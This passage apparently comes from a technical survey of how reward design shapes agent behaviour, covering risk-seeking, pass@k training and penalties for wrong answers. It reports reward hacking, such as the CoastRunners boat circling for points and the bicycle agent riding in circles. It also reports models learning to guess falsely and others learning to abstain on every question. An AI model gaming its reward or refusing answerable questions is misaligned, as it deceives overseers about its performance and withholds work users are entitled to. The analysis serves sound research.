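The survival term makes an agent cautious only if caution can keep it running. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, compares agents whose resources are growing with agents whose resources are shrinking. Both maximise expected discounted reward and stop permanently if their resources reach zero.

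In one case where resources grow on average, a safe action always adds 1 to the agent's resources. A risky action adds 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent chooses the risky action when it has plenty of resources. When it has fewer than 30 units, one loss would use them all up, so it chooses the safe action even though that gains much less on average.

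In one shrinking case, the safe action subtracts 16 units. The risky action adds 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. The agent chooses the safe action, which is better on average, in many situations. But when it has 16 units or fewer, the safe action leads to catastrophe at once, while the risky one gives it a 40% chance to continue, so it takes the risky action. In all 69 shrinking cases that Chen tested, the agent did this in the states nearest catastrophe.

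The agent bears the full loss of 50 and a further penalty of 100,000 for the catastrophe, so limited liability doesn't explain this gamble. A larger penalty would strengthen the incentive to gamble, because it would make a 40% chance of postponing the catastrophe more valuable. The agent has no safe alternative to gambling. The repair agent could have one if a report scored better than a failure.

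Chen also tested Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of each action by trial and error without knowing the odds. The learned values closely matched the computed ones (correlation 0.98 in a growing environment and 1.00 in a shrinking one). This suggests that the pattern does not depend on the agent knowing the odds, at least in a problem small enough for it to store a separate value for every situation.

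### Learning more from good surprises than from bad ones

An agent can also come to prefer gambles because of how it learns. Many agents estimate the reward each option brings and correct the estimate after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. If the same learning rate applies to both kinds of error, the estimate settles around the average reward.

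Suppose an agent's learning rate is 0.03 when a reward is higher than it expected and 0.01 when it is lower, and the agent repeatedly tries a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. When its estimate of the coin's value is 0.5, a win raises the estimate by 0.015 and a loss lowers it by only 0.005, so the estimate tends to rise. It settles around 0.75, where a win raises it by 0.03 × 0.25 and a loss lowers it by 0.01 × 0.75, both equal to 0.0075. If another option always pays 0.7, the agent learns to value that option at 0.7, because its estimate stops changing once it matches the constant reward. The agent therefore prefers the coin, even though the coin pays only 0.5 on average.

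Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give a general equation for the value such an agent learns:

E[u(X − m)] = x₀

Here X is the uncertain reward, m is the learned value, E is the average, and u is a function that the learning rule applies to the prediction error. The constant x₀ is a reference level, zero in the coin example. If u leaves the error unchanged, m is the ordinary average. If u triples positive errors and leaves negative ones unchanged, the equation for the coin becomes 0.5 × 3(1 − m) − 0.5m = 0, which gives m = 0.75. A convex u makes the agent seek risk, and a concave u makes it avoid risk.

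More experience does not remove this preference. Shen and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning with this rule converges on the distorted values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves a related result for asymmetric learning rates and shows that the learned value is an expectile, a kind of average that weights deviations above and below it differently.

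An asymmetric learning rule, unlike a floor, affects every uncertain reward, however small the possible loss. Scoring failure −1 instead of 0 doesn't correct this effect. The agent would value a coin flip that pays 1 or −1 at 0.5, although its true average is 0, and would prefer it to a guaranteed 0.4.

Despite this asymmetry, the agent still prefers the option more likely to succeed when every option earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With the same learning rates, it values a 50% chance of success at 0.75 and a 70% chance at 0.875. The asymmetry can change the agent's ranking when the options' rewards differ in spread, for example when one approach reliably earns partial credit and another earns either full credit or none.

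Methods that replace negative advantages with zero can create the same preference without estimating values. If half the attempts in a large group choose the coin and half choose the sure 0.7, the mean reward is 0.6. The coin's average advantage is −0.1 and the sure option's is +0.1, so ordinary training favours the sure option. If training replaces the negative advantages with zero, the coin's wins still count as +0.4 but its losses count as zero. The coin's average advantage rises to +0.2, above the sure option's +0.1, so training favours the coin.

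### Experiments with asymmetric learning

Psychologists use asymmetric learning rates to describe people as well as machines. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a model of human choice in which a higher learning rate for negative errors can represent greater sensitivity to losses or missing rewards. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), researchers fitted separate rates for positive and negative errors to the choices of human participants and of a language model that learned from results given in its prompt. Both responded more strongly to results that were better than expected. This finding about learning within a prompt does not show that training a model's parameters has the same bias.

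Shen and colleagues tested their rule on 30 people who invested between 0 and 3 euros per decision in a fictitious stock market. Each person played 80 rounds of three decisions, and the size of each investment affected the market conditions that came next. Consistently high investments led to the most profitable path, with an average return of 90 per round, while consistently low ones led to an average loss of 9.75. Seventeen people mostly followed the profitable path, and six mostly followed the losing one.

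The researchers compared three models of these choices, using a score in which lower is better. Applying the function u to the prediction error lowered the score by 500 compared with standard Q-learning, while applying it directly to the reward lowered it by only 23. Most participants were risk-averse after good surprises and risk-seeking after bad ones, so a single ratio of learning rates would not describe them well. The experiment supports the rule as a description of human choices, but the researchers did not train an artificial agent to take more or less risk.

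Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained artificial agents in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their rule changes the weight on a surprise gradually with its size, instead of switching between two learning rates. For normally distributed rewards, they show that the rule's estimate is at equilibrium when it equals the average reward plus a constant times the variance. More variance therefore raises the estimate if the constant is positive and lowers it if the constant is negative. With uniformly distributed rewards, the estimates did not match this formula, but a higher constant still gave a higher estimate.

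In one experiment, five agents with different constants chose between a fixed reward and an uncertain one over 20 rounds. Agents with higher constants were generally willing to give up more of the fixed reward for the uncertain one. However, the agent meant to be neutral was slightly cautious, which the researchers attribute to random exploration during training, and the cautious agents chose almost at random in some situations.

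In the other experiment, agents had 25 steps to reach a goal worth 1 in a small grid world. Every agent received the same penalty of 1 for each step in water, and half the time a strong wind pushed the agent in a random direction. The most cautious agent took a long way round and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The neutral agent took a middle route and earned the highest average reward. The risk-seeking agents took the shortest route, right beside the water. The share of time spent in the water rose steadily with the agents' appetite for risk.

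## What is learned when reward for progress is never taken back?

If an agent gains reward for every advance and loses none for retreating, it can learn to cover the same ground repeatedly for as long as the episode lasts. Rewarding only improvements on the best result so far removes that incentive. But it also makes variable results more valuable, because the agent keeps the reward from a good result and loses nothing for a bad one.

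### Agents that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point, earning reward on every stretch that led towards the goal.

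Suppose the rule gives a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. A ten-step circle, with five steps towards the goal and five away, earns 5 and returns the bicycle to where it began. Circling for an episode of 1,000 steps therefore earns 500. If the goal is 20 steps away and reaching it ends the episode, riding straight there earns 20 plus the reward for the goal. That reward must exceed 480 for the direct route to earn more than circling. If the episode has no length limit, no finite reward is enough.

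Discounting limits the total reward from circling. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever yields a discounted total of about 51, and a goal reward of a little over 40 makes the direct route better than this circle. But a designer who relies on a large goal reward has to know how much reward the agent could get by circling.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for advancing along it, but the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

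A penalty for moving away from the goal would have stopped the bicycle from gaining reward by circling. It would not necessarily have stopped the boat, because the boat's score depended on the targets and not on its position. Rewarding each target only once would have removed the benefit of circling for the boat.

### Charging for lost progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a general way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential, such as how close it is to the goal. The agent then receives a bonus at every step, on top of the task's own reward:

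bonus = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Here γ is the discount factor. The formula adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Once discounting is taken into account, these two amounts are equal, so everything between the start and the end cancels. Over T steps, this leaves:

total bonus = γᵀ × final potential − initial potential

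In the bicycle example, suppose the potential is the number of steps of progress, starting from 0. Without discounting, the five forward steps add 5 to the reward and the five backward steps subtract 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the forward steps add 4.75 and the backward steps subtract 4.75, so the full circle adds nothing in either case.

Without the γ in the formula, the bonus is simply the new potential minus the old one, and an agent that discounts later rewards can gain by going in a circle. On the first circle, the forward steps add 4.90 and the backward steps subtract only 4.66 because they come later. The agent gains 0.24, although before discounting the rule subtracts as much for every step back as it adds for every step forward.

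If the final potential is always zero, the bonus subtracts the initial potential from every policy's total, so the best policy stays the best. In an episode that never ends, discounting shrinks the final term to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any other change of this kind can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment, and a designer who knows more about the task may be able to rule the harm out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

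### What the theorem requires

The potential must depend only on the state, and the state must include everything that affects what happens next. The theorem also requires a correction at the end of the episode. Suppose the invoice-repair agent has a potential of 0.1 for each test that currently passes. If the episode ends with six tests passing and no correction, the agent keeps 0.6 for a failed repair. The last step must take that 0.6 back. It must also take back the full 1.0 from an agent that got all ten tests to pass, which leaves that agent with only the reward for success.

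The bonus can still help, but only with methods that give credit to individual steps, because it gives feedback during the episode on whether a step was useful. It has no effect on a method that adds up each attempt's rewards and compares the total with the group's mean. If the final potential is zero, all attempts from the same starting point receive the same total bonus, and subtracting the mean removes it.

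Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that learns the value of each action makes the same updates whether it receives the bonus or receives no bonus but starts with value estimates based on the potential. The bonus therefore works like an initial guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it. A bad guess may still slow learning, because the theorem is about the best policy and not about how soon an agent finds it.

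Small departures from the formula can again let an agent gain reward by circling. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping* caps each step's change at 0.3, so an agent that lost 0.6 in one step and regained it in two steps of 0.3 would be penalized 0.3 and rewarded 0.6.

### Paying only for a new best

A best-so-far reward is the amount by which a result beats the previous record. These rewards add up to the final record minus the starting value, so an agent gets 5 the first time it goes round the ten-step circle and nothing afterwards. Investment funds use a similar rule when they pay managers only for profits above an earlier peak, called the high-water mark.

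Rewarding progress without ever taking the reward back can make risky moves worthwhile. The Fiatlux robot earns 500 for each metre it climbs above its previous best and loses 200 if it falls. Suppose it has climbed two metres and the episode is nearly over. It can hold on, or lunge for another metre with an even chance of falling. If we ignore its other rewards, lunging increases its total reward by 150 on average. If a fall also took back the 1,000 it had earned for climbing, lunging would reduce the total by 350 on average.

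The incentive grows with the number of attempts. Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 or toss a fair coin that pays 0 or 8, and only its best result counts:

| Attempts | Sure 5 every time | Coin every time | Sure 5 once, then the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 7.25 |

A single toss averages less than the sure 5, but the best of two tosses averages more. The agent does better still by taking the 5 once and then tossing, because another safe attempt adds nothing while a toss can still raise the record to 8. A best-so-far reward therefore favours a mixture of attempts, most of them risky.

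The record is a floor on the reward, and it rises with each improvement. With a starting record of 0, every number in the table would stay the same if tails gave −1,000 instead of 0.

### Maximising the best reward in an episode

In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) train agents to maximise the largest single reward in an episode instead of the sum. In their example, an agent that has already received 6 chooses between an action that gives 12 or 0 and a safer one that gives 9 or 7, with equal chances in each case. An agent maximising the sum takes the safer action, because it gives 8 on average and the other gives 6. An agent maximising the largest reward takes the riskier action, because its largest reward will be either 12 or the 6 it already has, which averages 9, compared with 8 for the safer action.

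An agent that had earned nothing beforehand would prefer the safer action even under the maximum-reward rule. Because the right choice depends on the record, Veviurko and colleagues include the record in the agent's input. Some earlier methods averaged the uncertain future rewards before comparing them with the record. They would value the 12-or-0 action at 6 instead of 9, which could lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

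In one experiment, an agent steered a ball through a maze for 1,000 steps. Intermediate rewards rose towards the goal and were placed in every cell, or only in every second, third or fourth one. Two standard algorithms, modified to maximise the best single reward, worked with all four spacings. The ordinary versions, which add up rewards, tended to settle for a worse policy when the rewards were far apart. Leaving a rewarded cell means forgoing further reward there, which lowers a sum but not the best reward already reached.

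Veviurko and colleagues also trained a robot arm to push or slide a puck to a target. An algorithm that maximised the highest single reward learned both tasks, while its ordinary version learned neither. They suggest that the maximum-reward rule also spreads reward for rare successes more efficiently through the agent's value estimates. In both experiments, an episode counted as a success if the ball or puck reached the goal at any point. The results support using the method to reach goals, but they don't measure damage done on the way.

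### Learning only from the top attempts

A training method can also favour the best results across separate attempts. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, use a risk-seeking policy gradient, which maximises the average reward of the top fraction of attempts:

objective = average reward of attempts that score at or above the threshold

If the fraction is one tenth and the agent makes 1,000 attempts, the threshold is the score that separates the top 100 from the rest. The update makes each of those 100 attempts more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The other 900 have no direct effect on the update, whether they narrowly missed the threshold or scored zero. Training only on the worst fraction instead makes an agent avoid risk.

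Petersen and colleagues used the risk-seeking method to recover mathematical formulas from data. They tested it on 12 formulas, with 100 runs per formula and 2 million candidate formulas per run. It recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs on average, against 46.7% for an ordinary policy gradient in an otherwise similar system. For the square-root function, the figures were 96% and 5%. On that function, the ordinary method ended with a higher average reward over all attempts, but the risk-seeking method's best formula was better, which matters more when nobody will use the rejected formulas.

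### Training on the best of k attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Developers have long used it to test language models, and several recent methods also use it as a training objective.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, divide a model's attempts into groups of k and give every attempt in a group the reward of its best member. A wrong answer can therefore earn full reward because another attempt in its group was right. They also derive a formula that averages over all possible groups. The table applies it to eight attempts with k = 4 and compares the advantages with those from ordinary GRPO:

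| Successes in eight | Success, GRPO | Failure, GRPO | Success, k = 4 | Failure, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

With six successes and two failures, any group of four attempts includes a success and earns full reward. Pass@k training therefore does nothing to discourage the two failures, which GRPO would discourage strongly. It concentrates on problems the agent rarely solves and does little to make the agent reliable on the rest.

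Under pass@k training, the model kept producing varied answers when it was unsure, which made it more likely that one of them would be right. Rewarding wrong answers was not enough to produce this benefit. When Chen and colleagues gave full reward to a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers, performance fell, and it fell further as the share rose.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, extend the pass@k objective to rewards with more than two levels, where it becomes the expected maximum of k rewards. They illustrate its effect on risk with an agent that aims at a number but misses by a small random amount. The reward rises as the result approaches 1 and drops to zero above 1. With a larger k, the agent does best by aiming closer to 1. More of its attempts then exceed 1, but the best of the k attempts is likely to land just below it.

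They then trained two language models with k = 1 (ordinary training) and k = 8. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved within one attempt and within 16. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and they used an easy subset of it.

| Model and test | 1 attempt, k = 1 | 1 attempt, k = 8 | 16 attempts, k = 1 | 16 attempts, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
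| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and coding, training with k = 8 made the models slightly less likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but more likely to solve it at least once in 16. On the puzzles, it improved both results because ordinary training (k = 1) had stalled. Gemma2 solved only 12% of the puzzles at least once during training with k = 1, compared with 84% with k = 8.

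A developer can also change objectives during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards. The final model did better over several attempts than one trained with k = 1 throughout, and no worse on a single attempt.

Chen and colleagues tried the same order of training on a collection of puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B solved 12.9% in one attempt after ordinary training, 17.9% after pass@k training, and 30.8% after pass@k training followed by ordinary training. Much of the last gain came from cryptography puzzles, where accuracy rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone, and adding pass@k training first raised its overall score only from 45.2% to 46.8%. As in the ARC-AGI-1 experiment, the largest gains came where ordinary training had stalled.

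### Why single attempts can become less reliable

For any one problem, raising the chance of success in a single attempt also raises pass@k. It is therefore surprising that training on pass@k can make single attempts worse. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain this by the fact that one set of model parameters has to serve all problems. Pass@k training multiplies the update from each problem by a weight:

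weight = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

With k = 4, pass@k training gives a weight of 2.9 to a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 to one that it solves 90% of the time. If a parameter change helps with hard problems but hurts with easy ones, the harm therefore has almost no effect on training.

Suppose half of the problems are hard and half are easy, and a change to the model raises success on the hard ones from 10% to 11% but lowers it on the easy ones from 90% to 87%. Average success in a single attempt falls from 50% to 49%, but average pass@4 rises from 67.2% to 68.6%. Training on single attempts would therefore discourage this change, while training on pass@4 would encourage it.

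Barakat and colleagues prove that, when the two objectives conflict in this way, a small enough update for pass@k raises pass@k but lowers single-attempt success. If improving on hard problems also helps with easy ones, the conflict may not arise. This may be why Chen and colleagues found little or no loss on single attempts, while Walder and Karkhanis found a small loss in four of their six comparisons.

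### Searching for one great solution

In scientific discovery, a single success can be worth more than a good average. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on one unsolved problem and keep only the best solution it finds. They note that the model's average reward can be very low as long as it sets a new record once.

Their objective is a compromise between the average and the maximum. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, writes the value of a set of possible rewards R as:

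(1/β) × log E[exp(βR)]

Here E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much extra weight the objective gives to high rewards. The value approaches the average as β goes to zero and the maximum as β grows. The coin that pays 0 or 8 has a value of 4.8 when β is 0.1, so the sure 5 is still better. The coin's value rises to 5.5 when β is 0.2 and to 7.3 when β is 1.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no single β that worked well across tasks. A large β made training unstable early on, while a small one gave too weak a signal later, when improvements became small. Their method therefore adjusts β for each group of attempts so that the training weight is about as concentrated as it would be if half of the attempts shared it equally and the rest got none.

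The open model gpt-oss-120b trained for 50 steps on each problem, with 512 attempts per step. On a task to write fast code for a graphics processor, its best solution ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem in mathematics, where a smaller bound is better, it improved the best known value only from 0.380924 to 0.380876. These results come from the whole method, which also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions. A run cost around $500. An invalid solution scored 0 and wasted only computing time.

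### When only the best attempt should count

Rewarding only the best attempt suits tasks where the principal can discard the other attempts. In the earlier example, a careful edit works 30% of the time, while a drastic rewrite works 40% of the time but wipes the source files 10% of the time. If the repair agent makes four independent attempts on separate copies of the program, at least one succeeds 76% of the time with careful edits and 87% of the time with rewrites. The developer can delete any wiped copies, so the rewrite is the better choice.

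If the four attempts act on live systems instead, there is a 34% chance that at least one rewrite wipes files, and a successful repair in another attempt does not restore them. The pass@4 reward is the same in both settings because it depends only on whether at least one attempt succeeded. The same problem arises with a vehicle that can crash or an agent that sends messages to customers.

The principal must also be able to tell which attempt is best. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Among 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such answer is 28%. Rewarding the best score then gives the agent 16 chances to have a wrong answer accepted, and the principal may end up using that answer. Barakat and colleagues list unreliable checkers, along with limits on time and cost, among the reasons single-attempt accuracy still matters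 in practice.

How the policy will be used after training also matters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues can accept a model that usually fails because they need only its best solution. A developer who will deploy a model needs it to work when failed attempts can't be discarded. Training on the best of several attempts can still help that model discover solutions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no lasting damage. The developer can then switch to training on single attempts, as Walder and Karkhanis did.

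## What happens when a wrong answer costs no more than no answer?

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise an agent's score but never lower it. Penalizing errors makes abstaining the better choice on hard questions, and in several experiments it greatly reduced wrong answers. But such penalties have also taught some models to decline almost every question, including ones they could answer correctly.

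### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

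If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, then on any question an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Abstaining also scores 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above zero. A search tool may raise p, but guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software repairs pass unit tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale but may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains falsehoods. The researchers argue that a few extra tests for hallucination won't change much while developers compete on benchmarks that reward guessing. They published a later version of the argument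 in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

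These comparisons concern tests, but +1/0 rewards have the same effect in training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with such a reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The model abstained on 32.5% of test questions before this training and on none afterwards. Correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

### When an answer is worth the risk

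Suppose the three-level reward subtracts L for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of:

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores 0, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Statisticians call this condition Chow's rule. The table gives the threshold for several penalties and the expected score of answering at different values of p.

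| Penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A designer can set a confidence threshold t by making the penalty for a wrong answer t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. If the instructions omit the threshold, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. A single model could in principle adapt to all the penalties if the threshold were stated.

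A designer can also move the threshold by changing the score for abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, abstention earns a, and a wrong answer earns w, the threshold is (a − w)/(1 − w). When w is −1, raising a from 0 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 50% to 65%.

*TIAR* (2026) criticises the +1/0/−1 reward for fixing the threshold for answering at 50% however hard the questions are. Its own reward for abstaining falls from 1, when every attempt to answer a question fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds. But the expected reward for answering rises from −1 to 1 over the same range, and the two are equal at a success rate of 50%. The new reward therefore keeps the same threshold and changes only how strongly training pushes the model to answer above it or abstain below it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also ties the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question, and adjusts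 it during training if the model refuses too often or too rarely.

### Training with different penalties

Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized is not enough to make it cautious. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The prompt allowed the models to abstain and stated a penalty of 1 to 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, they would have scored far better by never answering.

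The researchers then built the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each run used a different penalty:

- With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong.
- With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2% during training. The models abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones.
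- With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell below 1%. Abstention on the easier puzzles shot up to 97% around step 80, then returned to 10% by step 300.
- With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

On new puzzles, the models trained with penalties of 1 and 2 abstained on 15–30% and got 95–99% of the rest right, compared with 84% for the model trained without a penalty. Their abstentions were therefore concentrated on puzzles they would probably have got wrong.

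Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. Without a penalty, 11.4% of the answers were wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25%, and the model still solved 87.6% of the problems, about one percentage point less than without a penalty. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34.4% of the problems and solved at most 63%.

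They also tried to train a single model that adapts to whatever penalty the prompt states, as Kalai and colleagues' proposal would require. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

An abstention can be useful if another model can take over the question. On MATH, the researchers first asked the model trained with the highest penalty, then moved to a less cautious one whenever a model abstained. This solved 90.0% of the problems with 1.58 queries on average, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 answers. Asking the same model again is less safe. On the logic puzzles, giving the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts raised correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong answers also increased because the first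 answer other than an abstention was accepted as final.

### Changing the reward for abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues kept the score for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the score for abstention. They trained two models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, when the models could abstain, Granite got 44.8% right and Qwen got 65.4%. The table adds the threshold that each reward implies.

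| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

At −0.5, the threshold is 25%, which is also the chance of guessing right among four options. A model therefore loses nothing by guessing at random, and neither model abstained. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be noise. Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is too large to be noise.

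A model can learn to abstain only if it sometimes abstains during training. Granite initially abstained on 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, and after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never did. When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% in the original model to 26%, but correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

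### Rewarding uncertainty without a negative score

A wrong answer can earn less than abstention even if no score is negative. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a response a reward of 1 if a second model finds nothing in it that contradicts documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. They call this binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer.

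They trained Qwen3-8B on people's requests to chatbots and tested it on two sets of factual questions. On PopQA, which asks about facts of varying popularity, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and it abstained on 27.5%. Its accuracy when forced to answer stayed about the same on both sets, so the training hadn't erased its knowledge of the answers.

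The same thing happened in longer texts. In biographies, the model's average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after training, mostly because it left out claims it would have got wrong. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Under the threshold formula, this reward should make a model abstain on every question. Abstention always earns 1, while an answer earns 1 only if it is right, so the threshold is 100%. Chen and colleagues attribute the actual result to the term that keeps the model close to its starting version. Replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" raises the reward, but replacing a correct answer moves the model away from its starting version without any gain, because a correct answer already earns full reward.

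Suppose training removes the wrong answers to each question and leaves the other responses in their original proportions. On a question where the model started with 60% correct answers, 35% wrong ones and 5% abstentions, it would end with 92% correct answers and 8% abstentions. On a question where it started with 2% correct answers, 88% wrong ones and 10% abstentions, it would end with 17% correct answers and 83% abstentions. The model would abstain mainly on questions it had rarely answered correctly.

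This works only if the term is strong enough. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, the model earned reward by giving very short, uninformative responses when the term's weight was 0.001, but remained informative at 0.003. They stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a much longer run.

### The abstention trap

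Gao and colleagues found that the ordinary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can push a model into abstaining early in training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. Most of the groups of attempts that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstention has a positive advantage in every such group, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to answer more questions correctly. At the smallest of the three batch sizes they tested, Llama soon abstained on every question. Every attempt then scored the same, so learning stopped. Agents that use tools can similarly learn not to act at all.

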